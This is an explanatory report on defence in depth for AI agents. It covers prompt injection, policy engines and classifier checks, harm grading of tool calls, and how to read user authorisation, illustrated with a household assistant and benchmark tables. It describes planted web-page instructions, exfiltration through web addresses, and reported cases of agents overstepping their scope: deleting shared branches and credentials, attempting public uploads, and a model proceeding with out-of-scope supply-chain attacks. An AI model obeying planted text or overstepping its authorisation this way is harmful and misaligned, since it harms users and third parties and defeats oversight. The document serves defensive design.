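# Layered security for AI agents, matched to what the user asked for and what the action can cost

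## What can go wrong when an AI agent acts, and why one defence is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools as well as writing text. It can buy things with a browser and a payment card, or use an email account to write to people in its user's name. The tools that make an agent useful also make its errors more serious. A reader can ignore a bad sentence in a chat window, but it is much harder to reverse a payment or take back a private letter that has reached the wrong person. The field of agent security deals with such errors and the attacks that cause them, whether they involve payments, messages, deletions, account changes or disclosures of data.

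A household assistant might have three tools: a web browser, the family's email account and a payment card. One adult, the account holder, set it up and owns the card. Most of her requests are routine, such as finding recipes, reordering dishwasher tablets or answering the school about a trip. But if something goes wrong, the assistant could use the same tools to empty the card or send the family's tax return to a stranger.

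### How an agent acts, and how planted text can steer it

When the account holder types "order the usual dishwasher tablets", the software around the model assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives. It contains the developer's standing instructions, her request, descriptions of the tools and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model responds with a tool call, which names one tool and fills in its details, such as the address of a shop's page. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt. The model then produces another call, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the model stops without finishing it.

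When an AI agent makes a payment, the model only writes text requesting it, and a separate program charges the card. A designer can put a check between the request and the payment, and many defences against harmful actions work at that point.

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, note that each cycle of the agent's loop is another chance for flawed logic or hostile text to enter, and that the errors can compound. Such hostile text, called prompt injection, is planted in a page, file or message and makes the agent follow someone other than its user.

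A web page can change what an agent does without anyone breaking into a system. In a harmless example, the account holder asks for a summary of a web page about descaling kettles. The page's author has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to end its answer with a joke about penguins. The agent gives her the summary and adds the joke. Her request and the web page reach the model as text in the same prompt, and current language models have no rigorous way to keep the two apart. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as one of the basic architectural weaknesses of agents.

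If an attacker replaces the joke with an order to forward the latest bank statement, the same trick becomes theft. The attacker may not need the email tool. Díaz and colleagues explain that an agent can leak data by opening a web address that has the data written into it, because the site's owner receives the address. A call that seems only to read can therefore disclose data. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the planted text can also end up in those notes and influence an unrelated task weeks later.

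### Five causes of a harmful action

Prompt injection is only one of several reasons an AI agent might take a dangerous action, though it gets most of the attention. Anthropic lists four reasons in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, drawing partly on a log of incidents among its own staff. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers.

The first risk is that an overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes a step towards it that the user would not have approved. In one logged case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are copies of code on a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. At home, an assistant renewing a library book might reach a login page, find a password in an old email and sign in with it. Anthropic considers such behaviour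 hard to catch because the record contains no hostile reasoning. The step looks like ordinary problem-solving, but it goes beyond what the user allowed.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a false belief. It may take a shared resource for a private one, or pick the wrong target. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who says "email Mike about the project update" when the address book holds more than one Mike. The household assistant could similarly send a medical letter to the wrong person. It could also misread the buttons on a badly designed shop page and buy something when it was only comparing prices.

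The third cause is prompt injection, and the fourth is misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

The four causes above explain how an agent comes to depart from the user's wishes. A fifth cause is the person giving the instructions, who may not be the account holder, or may be the account holder and mean harm. A visitor might use the assistant on the family tablet to order a phone, or the account holder might tell it to get into her former husband's email. In both cases the agent does what it was asked, so a check that only compares the action with the request will pass it. Díaz and colleagues cover part of this by requiring that a system reliably tell an authorised user's instructions from all other input. OpenAI covers the other part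 in the system card (the published safety record) for its GPT-6.2 models. The card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes safeguards against both deliberate misuse and unauthorised actions by the models "during otherwise legitimate work".

Blocking the action works whatever the cause, as Anthropic says of the four causes it lists. The causes still matter to a designer because they leave different traces. Planted text can show up in what the agent read, while an honest mistake may show up only in the name of the recipient. The system needs some proof of who is speaking to catch the visitor with the tablet.

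### Why the model's good behaviour is not enough

Defence in depth means placing several defences, or layers, between a fault and the damage it could do, so that a harmful action that gets past one layer may be stopped by another. A layer is worth having if it stops some harmful actions that the others miss. A second check that fails on the same cases as the first adds little protection, so estimates of how well layers work together must account for the failures they share.

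In *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, Microsoft describes four layers of defence for an agent: the model and its training; the filters and logs that run alongside it; the application, which sets the agent's permissions and workflows; and the information users get about what the product can do. Microsoft argues that no layer is enough alone and that the application matters most to people who build agents, because it is the only layer they fully control.

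Training prevents a lot of harm before any other layer has to act, but a model's obedience cannot be the only layer. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, show how much a measurement of obedience depends on the test. OpenAI built an evaluation that sets a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated security exercises, it completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code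 in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some runs the model's reasoning identified an action as outside the permitted scope and the model went ahead anyway. The institute had OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, a clean score on one test of scope cannot replace a limit on what the model can do. A designer who replaces one version of a model with the next may also get a less obedient one, as OpenAI nearly did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

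### Fixed rules and model-based checks

The remaining layers sit outside the agent's model and divide mainly into fixed rules and model-based checks. A fixed rule, which engineers also call a deterministic control, is a check that ordinary software enforces and that gives the same answer every time. Díaz and colleagues describe a "policy engine" that intercepts each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and requires confirmation between $100 and $500. A tester can try a $501 purchase and know that the same rule will still block it next year. Clever wording on a web page can't change the result, because the rule only compares two numbers.

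A fixed limit on the size of each purchase takes no account of context. It could stop a household assistant from buying a $620 refrigerator that the account holder chose and told it to buy, yet allow a $90 gift card for a stranger when a planted message causes the assistant to buy one. It would also allow nine more gift cards unless the designer capped the daily total. Rules about information have the same problem. An assistant may read a document and then send an email because the user asked it to send her sister a summary, but a thief can use the same two steps to steal the document.

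An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to pull out password-reset links, as Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security. They also offer a proof that permissions fixed in advance must fail. It relies on the halting problem, the result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. For any program, one can build an agent instructed to ignore all outside input, simulate that program, and carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if the simulation stops. Anyone with a perfect method for certifying agents as safe could use it on this agent to learn whether the program stops, so no such method can exist.

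Shi and colleagues' proof correctly shows that no general procedure can certify, before an agent runs, that it will never attempt a forbidden action. It does not support their conclusion that static access control cannot govern agents at all. A rule that blocks a forbidden call when the agent makes it does not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour, so the $500 limit holds even for an unpredictable agent. The email example is a stronger objection to static access control, because the permitted call and the harmful call are the same.

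Telling them apart requires context, which a model-based check can take into account by having a second model judge content or an action. Such a check can compare the refrigerator with the account holder's message and allow the purchase, and it can notice that nobody in the conversation mentioned gift cards. It can also be wrong. When Anthropic tested its check on a small sample of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions of over-zealous agents, 17% got through. Díaz and colleagues warn that novel attacks can still fool such models and that the models can fail unpredictably. They consider them inadequate on their own where an action is critical or irreversible.

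Google's approach combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. Díaz and colleagues argue that rules alone miss the context and that a model's judgement alone provides no firm guarantees. The two kinds of check work well together because they fail for different reasons. If a planted message deceives both the household assistant and the second model, the spending limit still bounds the loss. The gift card costs less than the limit, so the rule would allow it, but the second model has a fair chance of stopping it.

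### Why the same protection everywhere fails

People may ignore or turn off strict checks that apply to every action, even though a single level of strictness would be simpler. If the household assistant asked permission to open each recipe, the account holder would soon look up recipes herself or stop reading the questions. Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Some users start the program with a setting that removes every prompt, even though its name includes the word "dangerously". They then lose protection even for the few actions for which they would gladly have answered a question.

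Loose security everywhere is no better than strict security everywhere. An assistant that can do anything without a check is pleasant to use, but it can wire the deposit for a house to the wrong account. A middle setting for every action has both problems, because it still interrupts the user over a recipe and checks the house deposit no more closely.

Model developers face the same tension in training. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up at the first difficulty. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within scope.

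The solution is to match the protection to how much harm an action could do and whether the user asked for it. Opening a recipe can do almost no harm, so the agent can do it whether or not the user asked for that page. A refrigerator is expensive, but if the user asked for that one, a single confirmation should be enough. A transfer of savings to an account that no one in the household has mentioned should not go through at all. An order for one extra box of tablets that the user didn't request falls in between, and sensible designers could disagree about whether the agent should be allowed to place it or should ask first.

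Shi and colleagues express a similar idea as a ratio, dividing trust (confidence in the agent's information and in its plan) by the risk of the action. The action runs if the ratio is high, goes to the user if it is middling, and is blocked if it is low. A designer still has to find numbers for trust and risk, so the ratio is more useful for ranking actions than as a calculation.

OpenAI gives developers similar advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions, and to check in before doing anything irreversible or when the scope of the task changes substantially. The advice is sound, but a prompt leaves the model to decide when to check in. Microsoft regards that as the critical mistake in designing human review, because an ambiguous or planted instruction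 could then bypass the review. It recommends writing the triggers for review in code. For the household assistant, that means someone has to decide in advance which of its actions count as costly.

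## Grading actions by the harm they can do

To identify actions that can do serious harm, a designer first lists every tool call the agent can make. The household assistant can make well over a dozen. With the browser, it can open a page, log in, fill in a form or place an order. With the email account, it can search, read, draft, send, forward and delete messages, and change the account's settings. With the card, it can pay once or start a subscription. The designer then grades each call's sensitivity, which is the harm it can do, judged by how large the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it and who bears it.

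Sorting tools by name is the quickest way to start. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, graded 968 tools by keyword. It rated 920 as low risk because they only look things up, 27 as medium because they create or change something of limited scope, and 21 as high, including tools that send email, delete accounts or run commands. But a tool's name is a crude guide to the harm it can do. The scheme, which the paper calls a heuristic, rates a tool called "run-code" as medium and one called "python_exec" as high, although both run programs. It also gives every email the same grade, whether the assistant is telling a neighbour that his parcel has arrived or sending him the family's tax return.

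Toolmakers can also label their own tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, defines four hints for this purpose: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches the outside world. By default, a tool without hints is treated as destructive, unsafe to call twice and connected to the outside world. Because toolmakers can lie or make mistakes, the specification requires software to distrust the hints unless they come from a trusted server. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, recommends combining the hints with a local list of permitted tools.

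Younesi also gives an example of a request that needs more than one grade: "find my meeting and move it if the room is unavailable". Searching the calendar is harmless, but moving the meeting changes other people's schedules, and the agent may have picked the wrong meeting. The designer therefore has to grade each call with its details filled in.

### What to ask about each call

An action's grade depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it, how large the loss is, who bears the loss, how private the data is, and whether the effect leaves the user's own environment, meaning the accounts and devices she controls.

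The loss that remains after a reasonable attempt to undo an action is a better measure of harm than price alone. If the assistant orders the $620 refrigerator by mistake and the shop takes it back for a $60 collection fee, the account holder loses $60 and some time. If it emails the code for a $90 gift card to a stranger, she loses the full $90, because the stranger can spend it within minutes. Sending a message is free, but forwarding her sister's medical letter to the wrong person may do more damage than either purchase, because the disclosure can't be undone.

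It matters who bears that loss because the account holder has the right to accept a risk to her own money, but not to her sister's privacy. The boundary of her environment matters because she loses control of what crosses it. She can delete a letter still in the drafts folder, but once it reaches someone else's mailbox, she depends on that person's goodwill.

Published schemes use similar criteria. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for themselves, has twelve scores with three levels each, including reversibility, the sensitivity of the data, the number of people a failure could affect and the ways data could leak. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) also covers how defenceless the affected person is and how many other systems depend on what the agent changes. By that last measure, the email password is one of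 the most sensitive things in the household, because shops and banks send password-reset links to that mailbox.

A designer should grade an action by the largest loss that could remain, not by an average of the answers. Forwarding the sister's letter costs no money, deletes nothing and reaches only one person, so averaging in those mild answers would hide the serious one. An action can also be irreversible without being serious, such as sending a thank-you note.

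In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action within the user's workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

Detecting and repairing damage does not work for the worst grades, because detection comes too late and nobody can reverse the harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls for a preventive limit wherever a harm is both irreversible and larger than the institution will accept. Either the agent never holds the permission, or the action goes through a separate process that has its own authorisation and involves no agent. The account holder could apply this rule by giving the assistant no access to her savings.

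The agent's own model should not grade the harm its actions can do. Shang and colleagues took 157 recorded agent runs, rewrote one feature of the situation at a time and asked 20 models for the next step. In cases where no safe way to fulfill the request existed, the models they compared acted unsafely 38% of the time on average when the rewrite changed how harmful the direct result was, and 57% when it changed how many people or things the action affected. The exact rates are uncertain because other models judged the responses, and in a check on 84 responses such judges agreed with human reviewers about safety 79% of the time. Ordinary software, however, can count the people an action affects without error.

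### How Claude Code sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent work without routinely asking the user for permission, and Anthropic built it around three tiers of actions. Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, along with any commands the user has chosen to always allow. Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project folder. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, so the user can inspect these edits later and undo them. Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A model-based check, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides whether each tier 3 action may run.

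The tiers depend mostly on whether the user can undo the action and whether its effect stays inside the project. Ordinary software can usually check both without a model. The household assistant could use the same tiers, with looking up a delivery date in tier 1 and writing a draft in tier 2. Any action that sends a message or makes a payment would need a closer check.

Anthropic has since narrowed the two easy tiers. Claude Code now scrutinizes edits in protected locations more closely, even where the user's rules allow them. It also asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder. Reading a file changes nothing, but it puts private material into the prompt, and a later call could send it elsewhere.

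In tier 3, the classifier applies more than twenty default block rules. Anthropic sorts them into four groups, which have close counterparts in a household:

| Group of block rules | Examples in Claude Code | Household counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate (carry data out) | Mass-deleting cloud storage; sending internal data outside | Deleting the photo archive; sending the tax return to a stranger |
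| Degrade security | Disabling logs; changing the agent's own permissions | Turning off the bank's alerts; raising the assistant's spending limit |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from an outside source; searching password stores for one that works | Installing a program that an email recommends; trying an old password from the mailbox |
| Bypass review or affect others | Putting changes straight into the team's main code; altering jobs that the agent did not create | Accepting a contract before the account holder reads it; cancelling her sister's hotel booking |

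Actions that degrade security are easy to grade too low because they cause no immediate loss. Turning off the bank's alerts harms nobody that day, but the account holder may miss a theft the following week. A designer should grade such a change as high as the worst action it could hide or permit.

OpenAI has a similar list for Codex, its coding agent. Codex's automatic reviewer blocks actions that send private data to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, or weaken security in broad or lasting ways. It also blocks destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Neither company's list has a group for payments, so the designer of a shopping agent would have to add one.

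A user can override most of Claude Code's block rules by describing the exact action she wants. Anthropic calls these rules soft denies. A hard deny blocks the action whatever the user says. The only built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, but organisations can add more. A user who still wants to send the data must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

A hard deny is a model-based check, despite its name. Anthropic writes the rule in prose, and the classifier determines whether an action falls under it, so a misjudged disclosure can still be allowed. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate kind of deny rule, which software applies before the call reaches the classifier.

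If a household copied the hard deny unchanged, the assistant couldn't send the account holder's tax return to her accountant, even if she asked. Claude Code handles this problem with a list of trusted destinations. It can send data to a service on the list, but the exception doesn't cover deleting things there or using the service's credentials. A household could put the accountant's address on a similar list, which would let the assistant send documents there without letting it cancel the account holder's services.

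### How closely a person supervises the agent

The same action deserves a higher grade when nobody is watching. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, distinguish four levels of autonomy for agents that handle money:

- **Level 0, advisory:** The agent recommends and people carry out every action. Its grades mainly concern what it reads and discloses, since an agent that cannot pay may still leak a bank statement.
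- **Level 1, supervised:** The agent carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. If a designer grades a type too low, the agent will treat an exception as routine.
- **Level 2, delegated:** The agent carries out a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review its work periodically. The grade has to reflect how long a mistake could go unnoticed.
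- **Level 3, fully autonomous:** People set only goals and constraints. Since nobody looks at single transactions, the designer has to grade whole patterns of spending as well.

When people review an agent's actions only periodically, some actions that could have been undone become irreversible in practice. Suppose a shop accepts cancellations for 24 hours and the account holder checks the assistant's purchases on Sundays. She will not see an order placed on Monday in time to cancel it. A designer should therefore compare how long an action can be undone with how long it will be before someone reviews it.

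Long gaps between checks also make harm more likely. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* measures autonomy by the number of steps between human checkpoints. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful step would be about 1% over ten steps and 18% over 200.

Models do not reliably become more careful when supervision disappears. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. In one scenario, models at first held back from sharing customers' personal data outside the company, but they shared the same data when the user had approved the sharing in advance and then become unavailable. Some of this may be obedience to the earlier approval, but either way, a designer can't rely on the model's caution.

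### Where grades go wrong

An action's grade can depend on its destination. A programmer's agent uses the same command to upload code to the team's shared private repository and to a public one. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it. The classifier now checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic's rules also keep passwords and other people's personal data out of even private repositories.

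The remedy is to grade an action's effect and destination together. For the household assistant, "send an email" becomes at least three entries: a message to the account holder, one to a person she already writes to, and one to a new address. Software should look the address up in her contacts, because a planted message may describe a stranger as the family's accountant. Claude Code treats a repository as private unless it has evidence otherwise, which presumably prevents many false alarms, but the household assistant should instead assume that an unknown address belongs to a stranger.

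A harmless-looking command can also contain a harmful one. A user who allows every command beginning with "python" allows any Python program, including one that deletes her files. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had done this, and Anthropic found similarly broad rules among 43% of people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026. Auto mode suspends such rules. Narrow rules that match the text of a command can fail too. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push", the usual upload command, misses the same upload if the agent puts a folder name between the two words.

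Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what an action would do. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier judges the program. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats the whole chain as one action. If a deletion command refers to its target by a label whose meaning isn't visible to the classifier, the classifier blocks it until the agent writes out the actual location. It also blocks comments that act as commands, such as "/deploy", which starts a software release on some systems when written under a piece of code.

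The household assistant faces the same problem. Replying "yes" to an automated email may renew a subscription. A new mail filter that forwards all incoming mail to an outside address discloses every future email, even though it looks like a small settings change. Reading a bank statement and then writing to a stranger should count as one possible disclosure, even though each call might pass on its own. This will cause some false alarms, because the message may have nothing to do with the statement.

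Many small actions can add up to a large one. Mao and colleagues warn that the most damaging attacks on financial agents are often cumulative, with each step small enough to look plausible. People also split payments to stay under legal reporting thresholds. Checking payments one at a time will miss both, so the system has to keep running totals and grade each new payment by the total it would produce.

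Suppose Google's example limits, $100 for confirmation and $500 for a block, apply to the day's total rather than to each purchase. The first $90 gift card goes through, the second brings the total to $180 and needs confirmation, and the sixth would bring it to $540, so the system blocks it. An attacker could still buy one card a day and spend $2,700 in a 30-day month. A monthly total would catch this, but it would also lead to more confirmation requests during December's holiday shopping. The totals should be tracked per payment card, because a second assistant in the household could otherwise start again from zero.

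Designers should also keep totals of things other than money. Deleting two thousand emails one by one does the same damage as a single bulk deletion. Anthropic's classifier stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster. Disclosures also add up. A child's school and the hour she walks home reveal little separately, but a stranger who has both knows where to find her. The ARC scheme gives its highest aggregation score where an agent can combine information across sessions. Disclosures are harder to total than money because facts have no common unit, but software can at least count the assistant's messages to each outside address and record which files it has shared.

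The table below applies these criteria to the household assistant at the delegated level, with the account holder reviewing weekly. Low means there would be little or nothing left to repair. Moderate means a limited loss that she can mostly recover, high means a lasting loss of limited size, and severe means lasting harm that could be very large or fall on someone else. The grades do not depend on whether she asked for the action.

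| Action | Loss that could remain | Who bears it | Does the effect leave her environment? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a recipe page | None, if the web address carries no private data | Nobody | Barely | Low |
| Search the family's email for a delivery date | None, while the results stay with the assistant | Nobody yet | No | Low, but later messages to outsiders need a higher grade |
| Write a draft reply | None; she can delete the draft | Nobody | No | Low |
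| Reorder the usual dishwasher tablets for $18 | An unwanted box | Account holder | Yes, to a known shop | Moderate |
| Tell the school that her son will join a trip | A wrong booking, which a second message can usually correct | Her son and the school | Yes, to a known contact | Moderate |
| Buy a $620 refrigerator with a 30-day right of return | A $60 collection fee | Account holder | Yes | Moderate; high if the right of return ends before her weekly review |
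| Buy a $90 gift card and email the code to a new address | $90 for each card | Account holder | Yes | High; severe if repeated purchases build up a large total |
| Permanently delete a year of email | Records that nobody can restore | The whole family | No | Severe |
| Forward her sister's medical letter to a new address | Her sister's privacy | Her sister | Yes | Severe |
| Create a filter that forwards all incoming mail to an outside address | Every future letter and password-reset link | The family and everyone who writes to them | Yes, until someone notices | Severe |
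| Transfer savings to an unfamiliar account | Possibly all the money | The whole family | Yes | Severe; withhold the permission |

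## Establishing what the user actually authorised

Grading shows how much harm an action can do, but a designer also needs to know whether the user allowed it. People use "intent" to mean three things. The user's goal is the result she wants. Her authorisation is the set of actions she has allowed the agent to take, including their targets and limits. Her motive is her reason for wanting the result.

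Suppose the account holder tells the household assistant, "Write to the shop and ask for a refund on the kettle." Her goal is to get her $40 back, and she has authorised one message to one shop. The assistant might get the money faster by disputing the charge with her card company or threatening the shop with a bad review, but she hasn't authorised either. The assistant can't tell from the request whether her motive is honest, because the wording would be the same whether the kettle arrived broken or she dropped it herself.

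### Why serving the goal is not enough

Two cases that Anthropic adapted from its incident log show how an action can serve the user's goal without being authorised. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, used a search pattern to find the old ones and issued a command to delete them. This would have tidied the project, but the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. In the other case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user had authorised it to cancel one particular job, and the one it picked could have belonged to a colleague.

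The same gap can appear in a single detail of a call. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking assistant that, while ordering ingredients, finds a line on the recipe page telling it to pay with a particular card. Paying with that card completes the order and so serves the user's goal, but only the user should choose the card. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation, but their formal definition would allow it because it permits any instruction from an outside source if the resulting action serves the user's objective. A designer should therefore check the card, the recipient and the amount against the user's words, as well as the purpose of the call.

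Agents overstep in this way quite often in tests. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. Across 500 harmless tasks, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the agent and the model inside it. The agents' permission checks were off, so these figures measure what agents attempt without those checks. The figures may also be somewhat high, since a human reviewer confirmed only 76% of the violations that the automatic scorer flagged in a sample of 50 runs. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs, but it used scenarios designed to provoke overreach.

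### Five kinds of request

The wording of a request usually shows how much authority the user means to give. A designer can sort requests into five kinds and set a default for each:

| Request | Example | Permitted by default | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | "Is it too late to cancel the gym?" | An answer, from material the assistant may already read | Cancelling, or writing to the gym |
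| Gathering information | "Compare refrigerators under $700" | Searching and reading on that subject | Opening accounts, submitting forms or giving shops her details |
| Preparing an action | "Draft a reply to the school" | Reversible work that commits her to nothing | The step that sends, pays or publishes |
| Ordering a named action now | "Order the $620 refrigerator we chose" | That action, once, with the steps it cannot do without | Another model, a higher price or an added warranty |
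| Delegating a future action | "If it drops below $550 by Friday, buy one" | Watching the price, and one purchase if the condition comes true in time | Buying early, late or twice, or changing the condition |

Grammar is only a rough guide to whether the user wants an answer or an action. "Can you order the usual tablets?" is a question, but most people would expect the tablets to arrive. The assistant can treat it as an instruction because the user has specified the action and the item, and an unwanted box costs little. In "Can we move the savings somewhere better?", the user has specified neither an account nor an amount, so the assistant should answer without moving any money.

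Preparation needs a firm stopping point. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits to the program until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where she has made the setting that skips permission checks available. When she approves the plan, she also chooses whether to review each edit herself or leave the checking to the classifier. For a household assistant, the equivalent would be filling a shopping basket without placing the order. The designer has to check what each preparatory step does, because some shops charge a deposit to reserve an item and some shared documents show a draft to everyone as the assistant types.

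When the account holder asks for a specific order, she also authorises the small steps needed to place it, such as entering the delivery address. If the price has risen from $620 to $680 by checkout, the order no longer matches what she authorised, and the assistant should ask her before continuing.

Delegation gives the agent the most freedom because the user may be asleep when the condition is met. It therefore needs a spending cap, an expiry date and a limit on the number of uses. Software should store these limits where the agent cannot change them. For purchases, a mandate (a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy) can contain the limits.

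These defaults don't replace the harm grades. A user who says "Permanently delete last year's email" has named the action, but the action is severe, so the agent should still ask for confirmation.

### How Claude Code reads consent

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An action does not count as authorised merely because it is related to the user's goal. Anthropic gives "can we fix this?" as an example of a question that the classifier should not treat as an order.

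Anthropic contrasts "clean up the repo" with "force-push this branch" to show how specific a user has to be to override a block. Only the second message authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the shared server. If the classifier blocks something the user wanted, she can say so in her next message and let the agent try again. For a routine action, she can write a lasting rule instead.

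The source of a permission also matters. The classifier ignores permission settings stored inside the project folder, because otherwise a downloaded project could include settings that grant it permissions. For the same reason, the household assistant should not accept a payment approval found in a shared calendar.

Authority can also seem to grow when one agent passes work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally go, so a step the first agent added can look like the user's order. Anthropic runs its classifier at handover, when the user's actual words are still available for comparison.

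The check needs the user's words to work. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that received only the agent's tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted consent that did not cover the action's full effect. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Its product announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

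The same mistake could happen at home. The account holder says "sort out the school trip", and the assistant pays the fee, signs a medical consent form and sends the school her son's health record. A hurried reader might take her message as covering all three. One possible remedy is to separate the action into its effects and check whether the user's words cover each one. Her message arguably covers the fee, but it doesn't mention a signature or a health record.

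### Same operation, different permission

Most tests of agent security would not reveal this weakness, because a check can score well on them by learning that certain actions are usually bad. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that removes this shortcut. Each of its fifty scenarios fixes every detail of one operation, including the amount and the recipient, and varies only the evidence about permission. For instance, a refund may be allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after someone withdraws it.

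Every scenario has four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. They differ in the scope of the permission, its current status or who issued it, and some add irrelevant evidence. The permission often has a different basis in each lawful context, such as an active grant in one and an accepted handover of responsibility in the other. A check that always allows or always blocks the operation gets half the contexts wrong.

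The scenarios cover payments, clinical data, software, education and research, and customer documents. Three annotators with security experience independently labelled all 200 contexts. They agreed unanimously on 186 and settled the other 14 by discussion. Jing and colleagues set aside ten scenarios for development and tested on the remaining forty, which gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. When a check allowed an operation, it ran in a local test environment, and separate software confirmed the result. If the software could not read an answer, the operation did not run.

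They tested eight configurations. Three were general models that received the authorisation policy in their prompt, four were guardrails that applied a policy through their own interfaces, and the last, Qwen3Guard, was a content-safety filter included as a control.

| Configuration | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Lawful operations completed (of 80) | Unusable answers (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
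| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Designers can't use a content filter to check permission. One such filter, Qwen3Guard, allowed 90% of the forbidden operations, presumably because an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive or dangerous. Single-use permissions were among the harder cases for the weaker checks. Granite Guardian judged 62% of these cases correctly, and Qwen3.5-9B judged 75% correctly.

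The two perfect scores are encouraging, but 80 forbidden cases are too few to establish a very low miss rate. Even if the cases were independent, a check that misses almost 4% of forbidden operations would catch all 80 about one time in twenty. The cases come in related groups, so the evidence is weaker than that.

A broken check can also produce a low number of forbidden operations. In a separate comparison, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements, its findings and the supporting evidence along with its decision. It allowed no forbidden operations, but it completed only ten of the 80 lawful ones. In 125 of the 160 cases, the software couldn't read the answer's format, so the operation never ran. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer readable and raised the lawful completions to 71.

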